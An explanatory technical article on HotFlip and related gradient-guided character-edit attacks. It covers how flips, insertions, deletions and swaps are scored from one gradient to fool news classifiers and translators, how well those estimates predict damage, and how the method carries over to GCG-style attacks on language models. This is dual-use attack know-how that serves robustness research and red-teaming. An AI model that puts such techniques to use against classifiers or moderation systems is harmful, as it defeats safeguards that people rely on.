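# Gradient-guided character edits as attacks on text classifiers and translation models

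## Models that read characters, and what an attacker who knows their weights can do

A character-level adversarial attack is a small spelling change that causes a neural network to process a text incorrectly. People usually overlook or mentally correct the change, but the network may put a news story in the wrong category or produce a different translation. An attacker can find such changes by trial and error, but gradient-guided attacks are faster. They use calculus and the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to estimate which letter changes would do the most damage. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach for text classifiers, which sort texts into categories. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) extended it to translation.

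The translation paper opens with the arrest of a Palestinian construction worker over a mistranslated Facebook post. In October 2017 he posted an Arabic greeting with a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer at a building site in Beitar Illit, a settlement in the West Bank. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). Israeli police arrested him before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, and released him after a few hours. A police spokeswoman told the Times of Israel that he had been arrested "on suspicion of incitement" (Magid, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, 2017). Facebook admitted the translation error and apologised.

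Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou write that the translator mistook the Arabic word for another that differs from it by one letter, and Magid also reports a one-letter difference. Nobody outside Facebook seems to have established the cause. Commenters on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, noted that the posted word is one letter away from "slaughter them", which does not fit well with the milder "hurt". Others proposed a rare dictionary sense of the same verb, "to attack by morning", or a different lookalike word. Facebook's *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation* describes a network that emitted a placeholder for a word it could not translate and then consulted a lexicon. Nothing in that description suggests that the network read letters, and nobody attacked it. The case is therefore weak evidence about character-reading models,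 though it does show the harm one wrong word can do when people act on a translation.

### Why researchers built models that read letters

Most neural language systems of the mid-2010s began with a table that held one row of learned numbers for each word. Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2016), in *Character-based Neural Machine Translation*, name two drawbacks. The table is finite, so any word outside it enters the network as "unknown", and it ignores spelling, so the network has no access to stems, prefixes or suffixes. Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, give the example of "eventful" and "uneventful", which are unrelated entries in a word table, so if one of them is rare its row will be poor. These problems are worst in languages such as Czech or German, which have many forms of each word or join words into compounds.

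A character-aware model computes the numbers that represent a word from its letters, so it can do this even for a word it has never seen. Kim and colleagues' model nearly matched the best word-based model on a standard English corpus, using 19 million parameters instead of 52 million. Costa-jussà and Fonollosa measured their translator in BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Reading letters raised the score from 20.64 to 22.10 for German to English, and from 17.15 to 20.22 for English to German.

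Researchers also hoped that such models would cope with misspellings. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, expected that misspellings "may be naturally learnt". Lee, Cho and Hofmann (2016), in *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation*, built a translator that reads and writes single characters without dividing the text into words. They gave it a German sentence containing "solltne" for "sollten" and "nich" for "nicht", and it correctly produced "Why should we not be friends?" A comparison system that read subword tokens, frequent pieces of text that are often parts of words, produced "Why are we to be friends?" Lee and colleagues called their model robust against a few spelling mistakes, but that one sentence is the only evidence they print for this.

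### One word's path through the network

The main experiments in both attack papers use the architecture of Kim and colleagues, the CharCNN-LSTM. Their own illustration follows the word "absurdity".

Each letter can enter the model as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for that letter and a 0 for every other character in the alphabet. In an alphabet of only a, b and c, the letter b is (0, 1, 0). Multiplying the one-hot vector by a learned matrix selects the letter's embedding, a shorter list of numbers. The embedding has four numbers in the illustration and 15 in the models that Kim and colleagues trained. They also add a marker at the start and end of each word, so "absurdity" becomes a grid of eleven columns, one for each letter or marker.

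Next comes convolution. A filter, which is a small block of weights, slides along the grid. A filter of width three covers three neighbouring columns at a time and so makes nine stops on "absurdity", among them a-b-s, b-s-u and s-u-r. At stop *i* the network computes

f[i] = tanh(⟨C[i … i+w−1], H⟩ + b)

where C is the grid, H the filter, w its width and b a constant. The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add them up", and tanh squeezes the result to between −1 and 1. The network then keeps only the largest of the nine values. A filter therefore acts as a detector for some short run of letters, and its output records how good the best match was but not where in the word it occurred. The illustration has twelve filters, three of width two, four of width three and five of width four, which turn "absurdity" into twelve numbers. The larger trained model had 1,100 filters, with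 widths from one to seven.

These numbers, y, pass through one or two highway layers:

z = t ⊙ g(W_H y + b_H) + (1 − t) ⊙ y

Here g is a simple nonlinear function, W_H and b_H are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The network computes the gate t from y. Each entry of t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the matching entry of y to transform and how much to carry over unchanged. Kim and colleagues compared the nearest neighbours of words before and after this step. The neighbours of "you" were lookalikes such as "your", "young" and "four" before the step, but the nearest was "we" afterwards. The invented spelling "looooook" landed next to "look", which seemed to support the hope about misspellings. But "his" landed next to "hhs", so similar spelling still strongly affected which words ended up close together.

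A recurrent network of the long short-term memory (LSTM) type then reads the word vectors in order and carries a running summary forward. The original model uses this summary to give a probability for every possible next word, such as "is" after "absurdity". To make a classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues in HotFlip added one layer after the last recurrent step, which gives a probability for each of four news topics. For translation, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa used the letter-reading part to feed an encoder, and a second recurrent network, the decoder, wrote the translation word by word. Only the input side reads letters. The decoder picks words from a fixed list and marks anything else as unknown. In the translators that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked, the list had 49,000 to 69,000 English words.

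### Loss, gradient and access

One HotFlip example is a news item about the South African township of Soweto marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier gives a 57% probability to World, the correct category. With "mood" changed to "mooP", it gives 95% to Science/Technology. The altered item is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model fail. The change is a single flip, which replaces one character with another at the same position, so the edit distance between the two texts is 1. Edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements of characters needed to turn one text into another. Typing "nosie" for "noise", for example, gives a distance of 2.

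An attacker needs a number to increase, usually the loss, which measures how badly the output fits the right answer. For a classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the Soweto item it starts at about 0.56 and rises to at least 3.0 after the flip, because the probability of World is then at most 5%. The gradient is a list of slopes that show how fast the loss changes with each input number. If the slope for a number is 2, raising that number by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Networks learn using gradients, so the software that trains a model can already compute them. The attacker computes slopes with respect to the text and leaves the weights unchanged.

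Gradient-guided character edits require white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded a published model has this access, while someone using a translation website has only black-box access and sees just the output. Developers always have white-box access to their own models, so they can test them with these attacks even when an outside attacker could not run them. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that white-box attacks approximate the worst case for a given model and input, and so can expose failures that black-box attacks miss.

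### Why the search is hard

With images, an attacker who has the gradient can follow it directly in small steps. A pixel's brightness can change from 120 to 121, and a thousand such changes together may fool a classifier while the picture looks the same. Characters cannot be changed by small amounts. The one-hot entry for "d" is either 1 or 0, and a vector that is 0.99 "d" and 0.01 "P" does not correspond to any text a person could type. The attacker therefore has to choose among edits that each replace one whole character with another.

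There are a great many to choose from. Zhang and colleagues used an alphabet of 70 characters: 26 letters, ten digits, 33 other characters and the newline. Take a text of 200 characters, about the length of a short news summary. One flip can fall in any of 200 positions and put any of 69 other characters there, which gives 13,800 different texts. Two flips can fall in 19,900 pairs of positions, with 69 × 69 choices for each pair:

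19,900 × 69 × 69 = 94,743,900

At a thousand texts per second, a computer would take about 26 hours to run the model on every text with two flips. Three flips give about 431 billion texts, which would take nearly 14 years. HotFlip's classifier attack had a budget, or maximum number of edits, of 10% of the characters. That allows 20 flips in this text, which give around 10^64 possible texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore describe text editing under a budget as a combinatorial search problem. The gradient lets an attacker estimate the effect of each of the 13,800 single flips with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

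### What random typos had already shown

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tested translation models on ordinary spelling mistakes, before anyone attacked character-level translators with gradients. Belinkov and Bisk took transcripts of TED talks and swapped two inner letters in each word ("noise" to "nosie"), or replaced one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noise" to "noide"). They also collected errors that people had made, from Wikipedia edit histories and the writing of language learners, and replaced each word with one of its recorded misspellings if they had one. They tested a translator with the character-level front end of Kim and colleagues (charCNN), the character-to-character model of Lee and colleagues (char2char), and Nematus, which reads subword tokens. All three were trained on clean text and translated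 into English.

| Source language and system | Clean | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

These very low BLEU scores refute any general claim that reading letters protects a model from misspelling. The model that had translated "solltne" and "nich" correctly fell from 29.97 to 2.96 under keyboard typos. But the noise was heavy. A typo in every word is far more than most people produce, and even the natural errors replaced about 40% of the words in the French and German test texts. Models that read characters were not the only ones affected, since the subword system did worst of the three in every noisy column of the German rows. Spelling correction helped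 somewhat, but less than training on noisy text. Natural errors lowered Google Translate's score on French from 43.3 to 16.7, and running Google's spell-checker first brought it back to 21.4.

The figures also come from older models. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) repeated the comparison with recent multilingual translation models and large language models. They found these far more robust to many kinds of noise, even though none of the open language models they tested had used any technique designed for robustness.

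Random noise measures something like a model's average robustness, whether the model is old or new. Belinkov and Bisk used no gradients and placed their typos at random. Suppose ten of the 13,800 single flips of a text would change its classification. A random typo would find one of them less than once in a thousand tries, so a test with random typos would probably rate the model as safe on that text. An attacker who can rank the flips needs only one of the ten to rank near the top. Random typos also can't target a particular change in the output, so a test that uses them gives little idea of whether somebody could remove a "not" from a translation or turn a greeting into a threat.

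## Scoring every possible edit from one gradient

HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, can score every flip from a single gradient because it treats the entries of the one-hot vectors as ordinary numbers. The network multiplies these ones and zeros by a matrix, and it could also multiply 0.99 or 0.01. The loss therefore has a value even for inputs that nobody could type, and it has a slope with respect to every entry, including the zeros. At the last position of "mood", for example, the loss has a slope for d, which is present, and for P, which is not.

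### From a flip to a subtraction

Let J(x) be the loss on a text x, where x is the long list made by placing the one-hot vectors of all its characters end to end. If the attacker adds a small change v to this list, the loss changes by roughly

∇J(x) · v

Here ∇J(x) is the gradient, and the dot product multiplies each slope by the change in its entry and adds up the results. The sum is the directional derivative of the loss along v.

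Replacing character a with character b changes only two entries. At the edited position, the entry for a falls from 1 to 0 and the entry for b rises from 0 to 1. The change is therefore

v = (0, …, 0, −1, 0, …, 0, +1, 0, …, 0)

with −1 in a's place and +1 in b's place. All the other products in ∇J(x) · v are zero, which leaves

score = g_i(b) − g_i(a)

where g_i(b) is the slope of the loss with respect to the entry for b at position i. This is the first-order estimate of the flip's effect, meaning the change in loss that the gradient predicts without a run of the model on the edited text. For "mooP", it is the slope for P minus the slope for d.

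Every flip at a given position subtracts the same g_i(a), so the best replacement there is the letter with the largest slope. The subtraction matters when the attacker compares positions. If the current letter already has the largest slope, no flip at that position has a positive score. A flip also changes two entries by a full unit each, which is a large change, so the best-scoring flip may not actually be the best one, as Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) warn in *White-to-Black*.

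### Why one backward pass is enough

The forward pass runs the network on the text, layer by layer, to compute the loss. The backward pass works from the loss back to the input. At each step, it uses the chain rule to compute the slope for one intermediate value from the slopes already found for the values that depend on it. At the input, this gives a slope for every entry of every one-hot vector. The backward pass computes the slopes for the later layers only once and reuses them for every letter.

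This procedure, backpropagation, is a special case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing a full gradient takes less than six times as long as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as long. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the usual figure at four to five. The multiple does not grow with the number of inputs. Backpropagation needs more memory, though, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

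In the earlier example of a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70, the input has 14,000 entries. Forward-mode differentiation, which follows the effect of one input at a time, would need 14,000 passes to find their slopes, slightly more than trying every flip would take. The backward pass finds them all using about as much compute as a few runs of the model. The attacker then does 13,800 subtractions, one for each flip, and picks the largest result, without using the network.

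In a doctoral dissertation, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, Ebrahimi (2018) timed both kinds of search on sentences that averaged 44 characters, with an alphabet of 80. When one change was enough to fool the classifier, computing the true loss for every possible change took 10.3 seconds on average. The gradient-based search took 0.11 seconds, which was about 94 times as fast. That speedup is smaller than the almost 3,500 possible flips in a sentence of that length would suggest, perhaps because the software could run many altered sentences at once.

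### The same score from embeddings

Most software never multiplies by a one-hot vector. It stores the embeddings in a table and looks up the row for each character, which gives the same result faster. The attacker then has a gradient for the embedding but none for the one-hot vector. As Ebrahimi shows, the chain rule connects the two. If E(b) is the embedding of b and h is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i, then

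g_i(b) = E(b) · h

Subtracting the same expression for a gives

score = (E(b) − E(a)) · h

Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings, (1, 0) for a and (0, 2) for b, and h is (0.3, 0.4). The slopes are 0.3 for a and 0.8 for b, so flipping a to b scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The embedding formula gives the same score, since the difference between the embeddings is (−1, 2) and −1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.5. A flip scores high when it moves the embedding far in a direction that raises the loss.

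Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) use this form in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* to attack translation models by replacing whole words. They score every word in the vocabulary at every position with one matrix multiplication, and they note that this takes no more computation than computing the model's scores for its own output words. The formula also holds for characters, where the table is far smaller. HotFlip's classifier had 25 numbers per character, so scoring 70 possible characters at each position of a 200-character text takes only 350,000 multiplications.

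Michel and colleagues also found that their attacks worked better when they replaced each number in h with its sign, +1 or −1. The resulting scores no longer estimate the change in loss, but an attacker only needs them to rank the edits well. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) still uses the original form, applying it to subword tokens to find replacements in a model's written reasoning that would make the text less useful for training a rival model.

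### A worked example

Take an invented model with an alphabet of a, b and c, which gives each word four slots and fills any unused ones with padding, written here as an underscore. The word "cab" enters the model as "cab_". Suppose that one forward and one backward pass produce these slopes:

| Position | Current character | a | b | c | _ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
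| 2 | a | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | b | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | _ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |

The best flip changes b to c at position 3, which turns "cab" into "cac" and scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Changing that b to the letter a scores 0.5. At position 1, changing c to b scores 0.5 − (−0.1) = 0.6, because removing the c also raises the estimated loss. At position 2, the current letter, a, already has the largest slope, so both flips have negative scores, −0.7 for b and −0.2 for c.

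The table also includes some changes that are not letter flips. Replacing the a with padding would leave a gap in the middle of the word, which real text never has, so the attacker has to exclude such changes. Replacing the padding at position 4 with a letter is valid and inserts that letter at the end of the word. Inserting b there scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

### Insertions, deletions and swaps

An insertion anywhere else also moves the letters that follow it. If the attacker inserts b at position 2 of "cab_", the a moves to position 3 and the old b moves to position 4, which gives "cbab". Ebrahimi and colleagues treat this as a chain of flips, one in each slot whose contents change:

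| Position | Before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | c | 0 |
| 2 | a | b | −0.7 |
| 3 | b | a | 0.5 |
| 4 | _ | b | 0.6 |

The insertion scores −0.7 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.4. In general, if x_k is the character originally at position k and the word has n slots, inserting b at position j scores

g_j(b) − g_j(x_j) + Σ [g_k(x_{k−1}) − g_k(x_k)], summed over k = j+1, …, n

The first two terms represent an ordinary flip at the insertion point. The sum accounts for the shift, in which each later slot receives the character that was to its left. The formula needs at least one slot of padding at the end of the word to hold the shifted last letter.

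A deletion moves the later letters to the left instead. Deleting the c from "cab_" leaves "ab__". Position 1 changes from c to a (0.3), position 2 from a to b (−0.7) and position 3 from b to padding (0.1), while position 4 stays the same. The total is −0.3, so by the gradient's estimate this deletion should lower the loss and make the model's answer slightly better.

A swap exchanges two neighbouring letters, as in the typo "nosie". Ebrahimi and colleagues added it in their translation paper. They describe it as a vector like the others but do not give its formula. A swap equals two flips, because no other letter moves. Swapping the a and b of "cab" to make "cba" scores −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2, and swapping the c and a to make "acb" scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

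How far the letters shift depends on how the model arranges its input. The CharCNN-LSTM gives each word its own row of slots, so an insertion shifts only later letters in the same word. If the model adds an end-of-word marker, as Kim and colleagues' does, the marker shifts too and adds another flip to the chain. In a model that reads a text as one string of characters, an insertion shifts every character after it, so an insertion near the start of a 200-character text would become a chain of up to about 200 flips. Gil and colleagues attacked a toxicity classifier that reads text this way, and they used only flips, for simplicity.

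The sum can also be inaccurate when an edit shifts letters. The CharCNN-LSTM keeps each filter's strongest match in a word, regardless of position, so a run of letters may have almost the same effect after it moves one slot to the right, even if the individual flips have large scores.

### Comparing edits of different sizes

Edits that change many slots add up more slopes, so their scores tend to be further from zero than those of single flips. The highest-scoring edit of "cab_" inserts "b" at the front, which makes "bcab" and changes all four slots. It scores 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.5, almost twice as much as the best flip.

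In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues correct for this by dividing each score by the length of its vector v, which estimates how much the loss rises per unit of distance the input moves. A flip changes two entries by 1 each, so a chain of N flips changes 2N entries, and by Pythagoras's theorem the length of v, or its L2 norm, is √(2N). The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which is 2N, so dividing by it penalises long chains more heavily. The table compares the two for a selection of edits.

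| Edit of "cab" | Result | Flips (N) | Score | Divided by √(2N) | Divided by 2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip b to c | cac | 1 | 0.8 | 0.57 | **0.40** |
| Insert c at position 3 | cacb | 2 | 1.4 | **0.70** | 0.35 |
| Insert b at position 1 | bcab | 4 | **1.5** | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Insert b at position 2 | cbab | 3 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Swap a and b | cba | 2 | −0.2 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Delete c | ab | 3 | −0.3 | −0.12 | −0.05 |

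The bold figures are the highest for any single edit of this word, including those not listed. Each scoring method ranks a different edit first, so in principle the choice of method matters. If the attacker can make a limited number of edits and an insertion counts as one, as a flip does, the undivided score directly estimates what that edit would gain. But a gradient describes the loss close to the original text, and a long chain moves the input further away, which is a reason to discount its score.

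In the translation paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues tried both norms and found that normalising "had little impact", though they give no figures for the comparison. If an attacker uses only flips, normalising doesn't change the ranking, because every score is divided by the same √2.

### What an insertion costs

In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues report that insertions and deletions are n times slower to generate than flips, where n is the largest number of characters allowed in a word. They therefore left both out when they trained a classifier to resist attacks. The difference fits the formulas, since a flip needs one subtraction and an insertion needs up to n. None of this extra work requires another run of the network.

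Most of the extra work is also avoidable. The letters after an insertion point shift in the same way whichever letter the attacker inserts, so each position needs only one total for the whole alphabet, and a running sum from the right-hand end of the word gives all these totals. In "cab_", the shift contributes 0.6 for an insertion at position 3, 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 at position 2 and 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9 at position 1. The attacker then adds the score of the flip at the insertion point, so inserting b at position 1 scores 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, as above. In their later work on translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues did train on insertions, deletions and swaps as well as flips.

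Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoid the chains in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* by placing a special empty character before, between and after the letters, so that "Hello" becomes "␣H␣e␣l␣l␣o␣", with ␣ standing for the empty character. An insertion then takes a single replacement, of an empty character with a letter, and a deletion takes a single replacement of a letter with the empty character. The attacker removes the remaining empty characters before giving the text to the model. By their formula, a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 has at most 71 × 401 = 28,471 such replacements, roughly twice the number of flips. But the model never receives the empty character as input, so the gradient has no slope for it. They have to run the model on the edited texts instead, and they save time by first testing which positions matter most.

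The change of length is also a problem for defenders, because some methods for proving that a model resists attack assume an input of fixed length. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that this restricts these methods to replacements.

### One edit, several changed positions

The chain of flips is used to compute the score, but its length is a poor measure of how different the text looks to a reader. "Cab" becomes "cbab" with one insertion, so their edit distance is 1, but three of the four slots hold different characters. The number of slots that differ is the Hamming distance, which allows only replacements. According to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), attacks that limit the distance between the original and altered texts usually use either edit distance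 or Hamming distance.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes two sequences of equal length that are only two edits apart but differ at every position. With letters, for example, deleting the first "a" from "abcabc" and adding an "a" at the end gives "bcabca", which differs from the original at all six positions.

How edits are counted affects what an attacker's budget allows. Ebrahimi and colleagues state that a search of r steps finds a text at most r flips away from the original, but a single insertion step can change every slot in a word. A swap is also one step, but it changes two slots and normally has an edit distance of 2. A limit of 20 "changes" could therefore allow 20 replaced letters, or 20 swaps with a total edit distance of 40.

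## How well the estimate predicts the real change in loss

The gradient describes how the loss changes only very close to the current text. Replacing one character with another is a larger step, and the gradient can change along the way, so the first-order estimate usually has some error. That error matters to an attacker only if it pushes the most damaging edits down the ranking.

### What the estimate leaves out

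Taylor's theorem writes the loss after an edit v as a series:

J(x + v) = J(x) + ∇J(x) · v + ½ vᵀQv + …

Here Q is the table of second derivatives, which records how fast each slope changes as each input entry changes. The expression vᵀQv multiplies every pair of entries in v by the matching second derivative and adds up the results. The first-order estimate keeps ∇J(x) · v and drops everything after it. For a flip from a to b, v has only two entries that are not zero, so the second-order term is

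½ [Q(b,b) − 2Q(a,b) + Q(a,a)]

with all three second derivatives taken at the edited position.

In the "cab" example, the best flip changed b to c at position 3 and scored 0.8. Suppose Q(c,c) is −0.6, Q(b,c) is 0.1 and Q(b,b) is −0.2. The second-order term is then ½ (−0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2) = −0.5, which lowers the predicted rise in loss to 0.3. Changing c to b at position 1 scored 0.6, so it becomes the better choice if its own correction is small.

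Some errors are larger than this because parts of a network change slope abruptly. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. At an input of −0.5, both the output and the gradient are zero. A flip that raises the input by 2.0, to 1.5, also raises the output to 1.5, but the estimated change is zero. Adding the second-order term would not help, because a ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, so its second derivative at −0.5 is also zero.

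The table gives this case and three others.

| Part of the network | What the flip does | Estimated change in output | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, switched off | Raises the input from −0.5 to 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| ReLU, switched on | Lowers the input from 0.5 to −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| tanh, nearly flat | Lowers the input from 3 to −1 | −0.04 | −1.76 |
| Maximum over positions, now 0.7 | Raises a match elsewhere from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |

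The last row matters for the CharCNN-LSTM, which keeps only each filter's strongest match in a word. The gradient through a filter reaches only the letters in that match, so the estimate doesn't count a stronger match that a flip creates elsewhere in the word. The classifier in HotFlip had 1,000 filters, and different filters will often have their strongest matches in different places. Few letters are therefore likely to have a gradient of exactly zero, but many gradients will leave out some of a flip's effect.

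Valencia and Hendrix (2023) found the same problem in a model that reads RNA one letter at a time, described in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*. They score a flip with the same formula and attribute the formula's errors to gradient saturation (flat regions like the one in the tanh row).

One remedy is to average the slope along the path from the old letter to the new one. In the first ReLU example, the slope is 0 for the first quarter of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.75, and 0.75 × 2.0 gives the correct answer, 1.5. But each flip has its own path, and each point on a path needs a separate forward and backward pass. Sampling four points for each of the 13,800 flips in the 200-character text would take 55,200 pairs of passes, while running the model on every edited text takes only 13,800 forward passes. Averaging saves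 work only if many flips can share one path. Valencia and Hendrix developed a method based on averaged gradients and report that its scores correlate strongly with the effects of synonymous mutations, which change the RNA but not the protein it encodes. They also say that efficient approximation is difficult in their setting.

### Errors that leave the ranking alone

An estimate can be far too small and still rank the flips correctly. Suppose a classifier with two categories gives the correct one a probability of 99.9%. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score of the correct category minus the score of the other, here about 6.9. At this point, the loss rises at a rate of only 0.001 for each unit that z falls. If a flip lowers z by 8, the estimated rise is 0.008, but the true rise is about 1.39, and the classifier's answer changes.

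The error is harmless within this text because every flip affects the loss through z, so the same factor of 0.001 shrinks every estimate and their order stays the same. The factor differs between texts. If the classifier assigns the correct category a probability of only 57%, the factor is 0.43, and the estimates are hundreds of times larger for flips that move z by the same amount. A translation model's loss is the sum of the losses of many output words, each with its own factor, so errors of this kind can change the order even within one sentence.

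### The test on German-English translation

In their translation paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues checked the estimate on a German test set of about 1,100 sentences. They flipped one character in every word, choosing the flip with the highest estimate and excluding any that produced another word in the vocabulary. For each altered sentence, they added up the estimates for all its flips and compared the total with the true rise in the translator's loss.

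The Spearman correlation between the estimated and true increases in loss was 0.61. Spearman's coefficient compares rankings. It is 1 if two measures give the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. If both measures followed bell curves, 0.61 would mean that the estimate orders two randomly chosen sentences correctly about 72% of the time. The estimates also varied less than the true increases, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to "linearization bias". They call the correlation moderate and conclude that the estimate can be used to rank edits.

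That conclusion is reasonable, but the test compared whole sentences with every word altered, whereas an attacker needs to rank the possible flips within one sentence. Sentence length may have inflated the correlation. A long sentence has more flips to add up and usually more output words to get wrong, which would raise both the total estimate and the real change in loss even if the estimate were poor at telling one flip from another. Other features of the test probably lowered the correlation. The factors described above differ between sentences, and flips made together can strengthen or weaken each other, which a sum of separate estimates leaves out. The test also included only the flips with the highest estimates, so it could not show how well the estimate separates good flips from bad ones. The correlation within a sentence could be higher or lower than 0.61.

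Even a moderate correlation is very useful when there are thousands of candidates. Suppose a correlation of 0.61 did hold among the 13,800 single flips of a 200-character text, again assuming bell curves. The flip with the highest estimate would then typically raise the loss more than about 99% of the others. It would probably not be the best flip, since about 138 others would still raise the loss more, but an attacker rarely needs the best one.

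The estimate is much less useful for predicting the loss itself. An estimated rise of 2 doesn't mean that the loss will rise by 2, and the attacker can't tell from it whether the classifier will change its answer. To find out, the attacker has to run the model on the edited text. Each check requires one forward pass, so checking a short list of the best-scoring edits takes little compute. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, for example, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) compute the true effect of the 100 best-scoring replacements before choosing one.

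### The price in extra flips

A more practical measure is how many extra edits an attacker needs because of the estimate's errors. On their HotFlip poster, Ebrahimi and colleagues compare the gradient method with a search that computes the exact loss of every possible change. The gradient method needed one more flip on average than the exact search to fool the news classifier, but it was "significantly faster".

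If the exact search adds one flip at a time and fools the classifier after five flips of a 200-character text, it has run the model on about 69,000 edited texts. A gradient search that needs six flips takes six forward and six backward passes, plus a forward pass to check the final result. In Ebrahimi's timings, the gradient search saved less time than these counts suggest, but the saving was still large.

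HotFlip allows 20 flips in a text of this length, so one extra flip matters little. It matters more if the attacker wants the change to go unnoticed, because an attack that could have succeeded with one altered letter may now need two. A developer who uses the attack to measure robustness may also judge a model somewhat safer than it is, because when the gradient method fails with a limit of three flips, three other flips might still have worked.

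The poster's comparison is in some ways better evidence than the correlation, because it measures what the attacker is trying to achieve, but it is an average for one classifier. There is no equally simple comparison for translation, because random edits do almost as much damage as gradient-guided ones when the attacker only wants a bad translation.

### Measurements on larger models

Most recent language models take subword tokens as input, and their vocabularies are far larger than an alphabet. An attacker can use the same estimate to rank replacement tokens, but there are many more candidates, and some are far from the original token.

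Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tested the estimate on four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, using passages from Wikipedia. They picked positions at random, used the gradient to list the 50 most promising tokens for each one, and kept whichever raised the true loss most. These replacements did more damage than random tokens at the same positions on all six models. However, the attack tried 50 tokens at each position, while the random control tried only one. The best of 50 random tokens would also do more damage than a single random token, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the gradient.

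Distance may explain part of the error in such models. In one-hot form, every flip has the same length, √2, but the embeddings of two tokens can be close together or far apart. Doubling the distance in the same direction doubles the first-order estimate but quadruples the second-order term it omits. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) attribute the estimate's inaccuracy to distant replacements. They used the gradient to estimate how uncertain each token would make the model, in order to find glitch tokens, which a model cannot reliably repeat when asked. Their method considers only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. Across ten language models, enlarging this neighbourhood generally reduced the number of glitch tokens found.

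This fits the explanation, but the evidence is indirect because counts of glitch tokens do not measure the error in the estimate. Clustering could also explain the result. Wu and colleagues note that earlier researchers had observed that glitch tokens often cluster together in embedding space, so a search that stays close to one glitch token might find others even if its estimates were no more accurate.

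Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined the ranking more directly. They were searching for short prompts that strongly activate particular latents in Gemma 2 2B. Latents are directions in a model's internal activity that researchers try to match with recognisable features of text. Their starting point was GCG, an attack on language models that uses HotFlip's estimate to choose candidate tokens. For each of 50 latents, they revisited the most and least successful of six earlier searches, sampled 64 new replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores, and recorded which ones increased the activation.

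The estimate was poor at predicting whether a replacement would help. Successful replacements were spread almost evenly across the 1,024 ranks, whereas an accurate ranking would have concentrated them near the top. The estimate did sometimes rank an exceptionally good replacement highly. The largest gains tended to come from the top ranks, which held a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

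The even spread is weaker evidence against the estimate than it seems, because the 1,024 tokens were already the top of a much larger vocabulary, and telling them apart is harder than telling good tokens from bad ones. When Cardoso and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary at random, tokens with better gradient ranks produced more of the improvements. They also tried tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that point in the text. Many of these increased the activation despite middling gradient ranks, and some did so despite ranks near the bottom. Those near the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, so the errors there look systematic rather than random.

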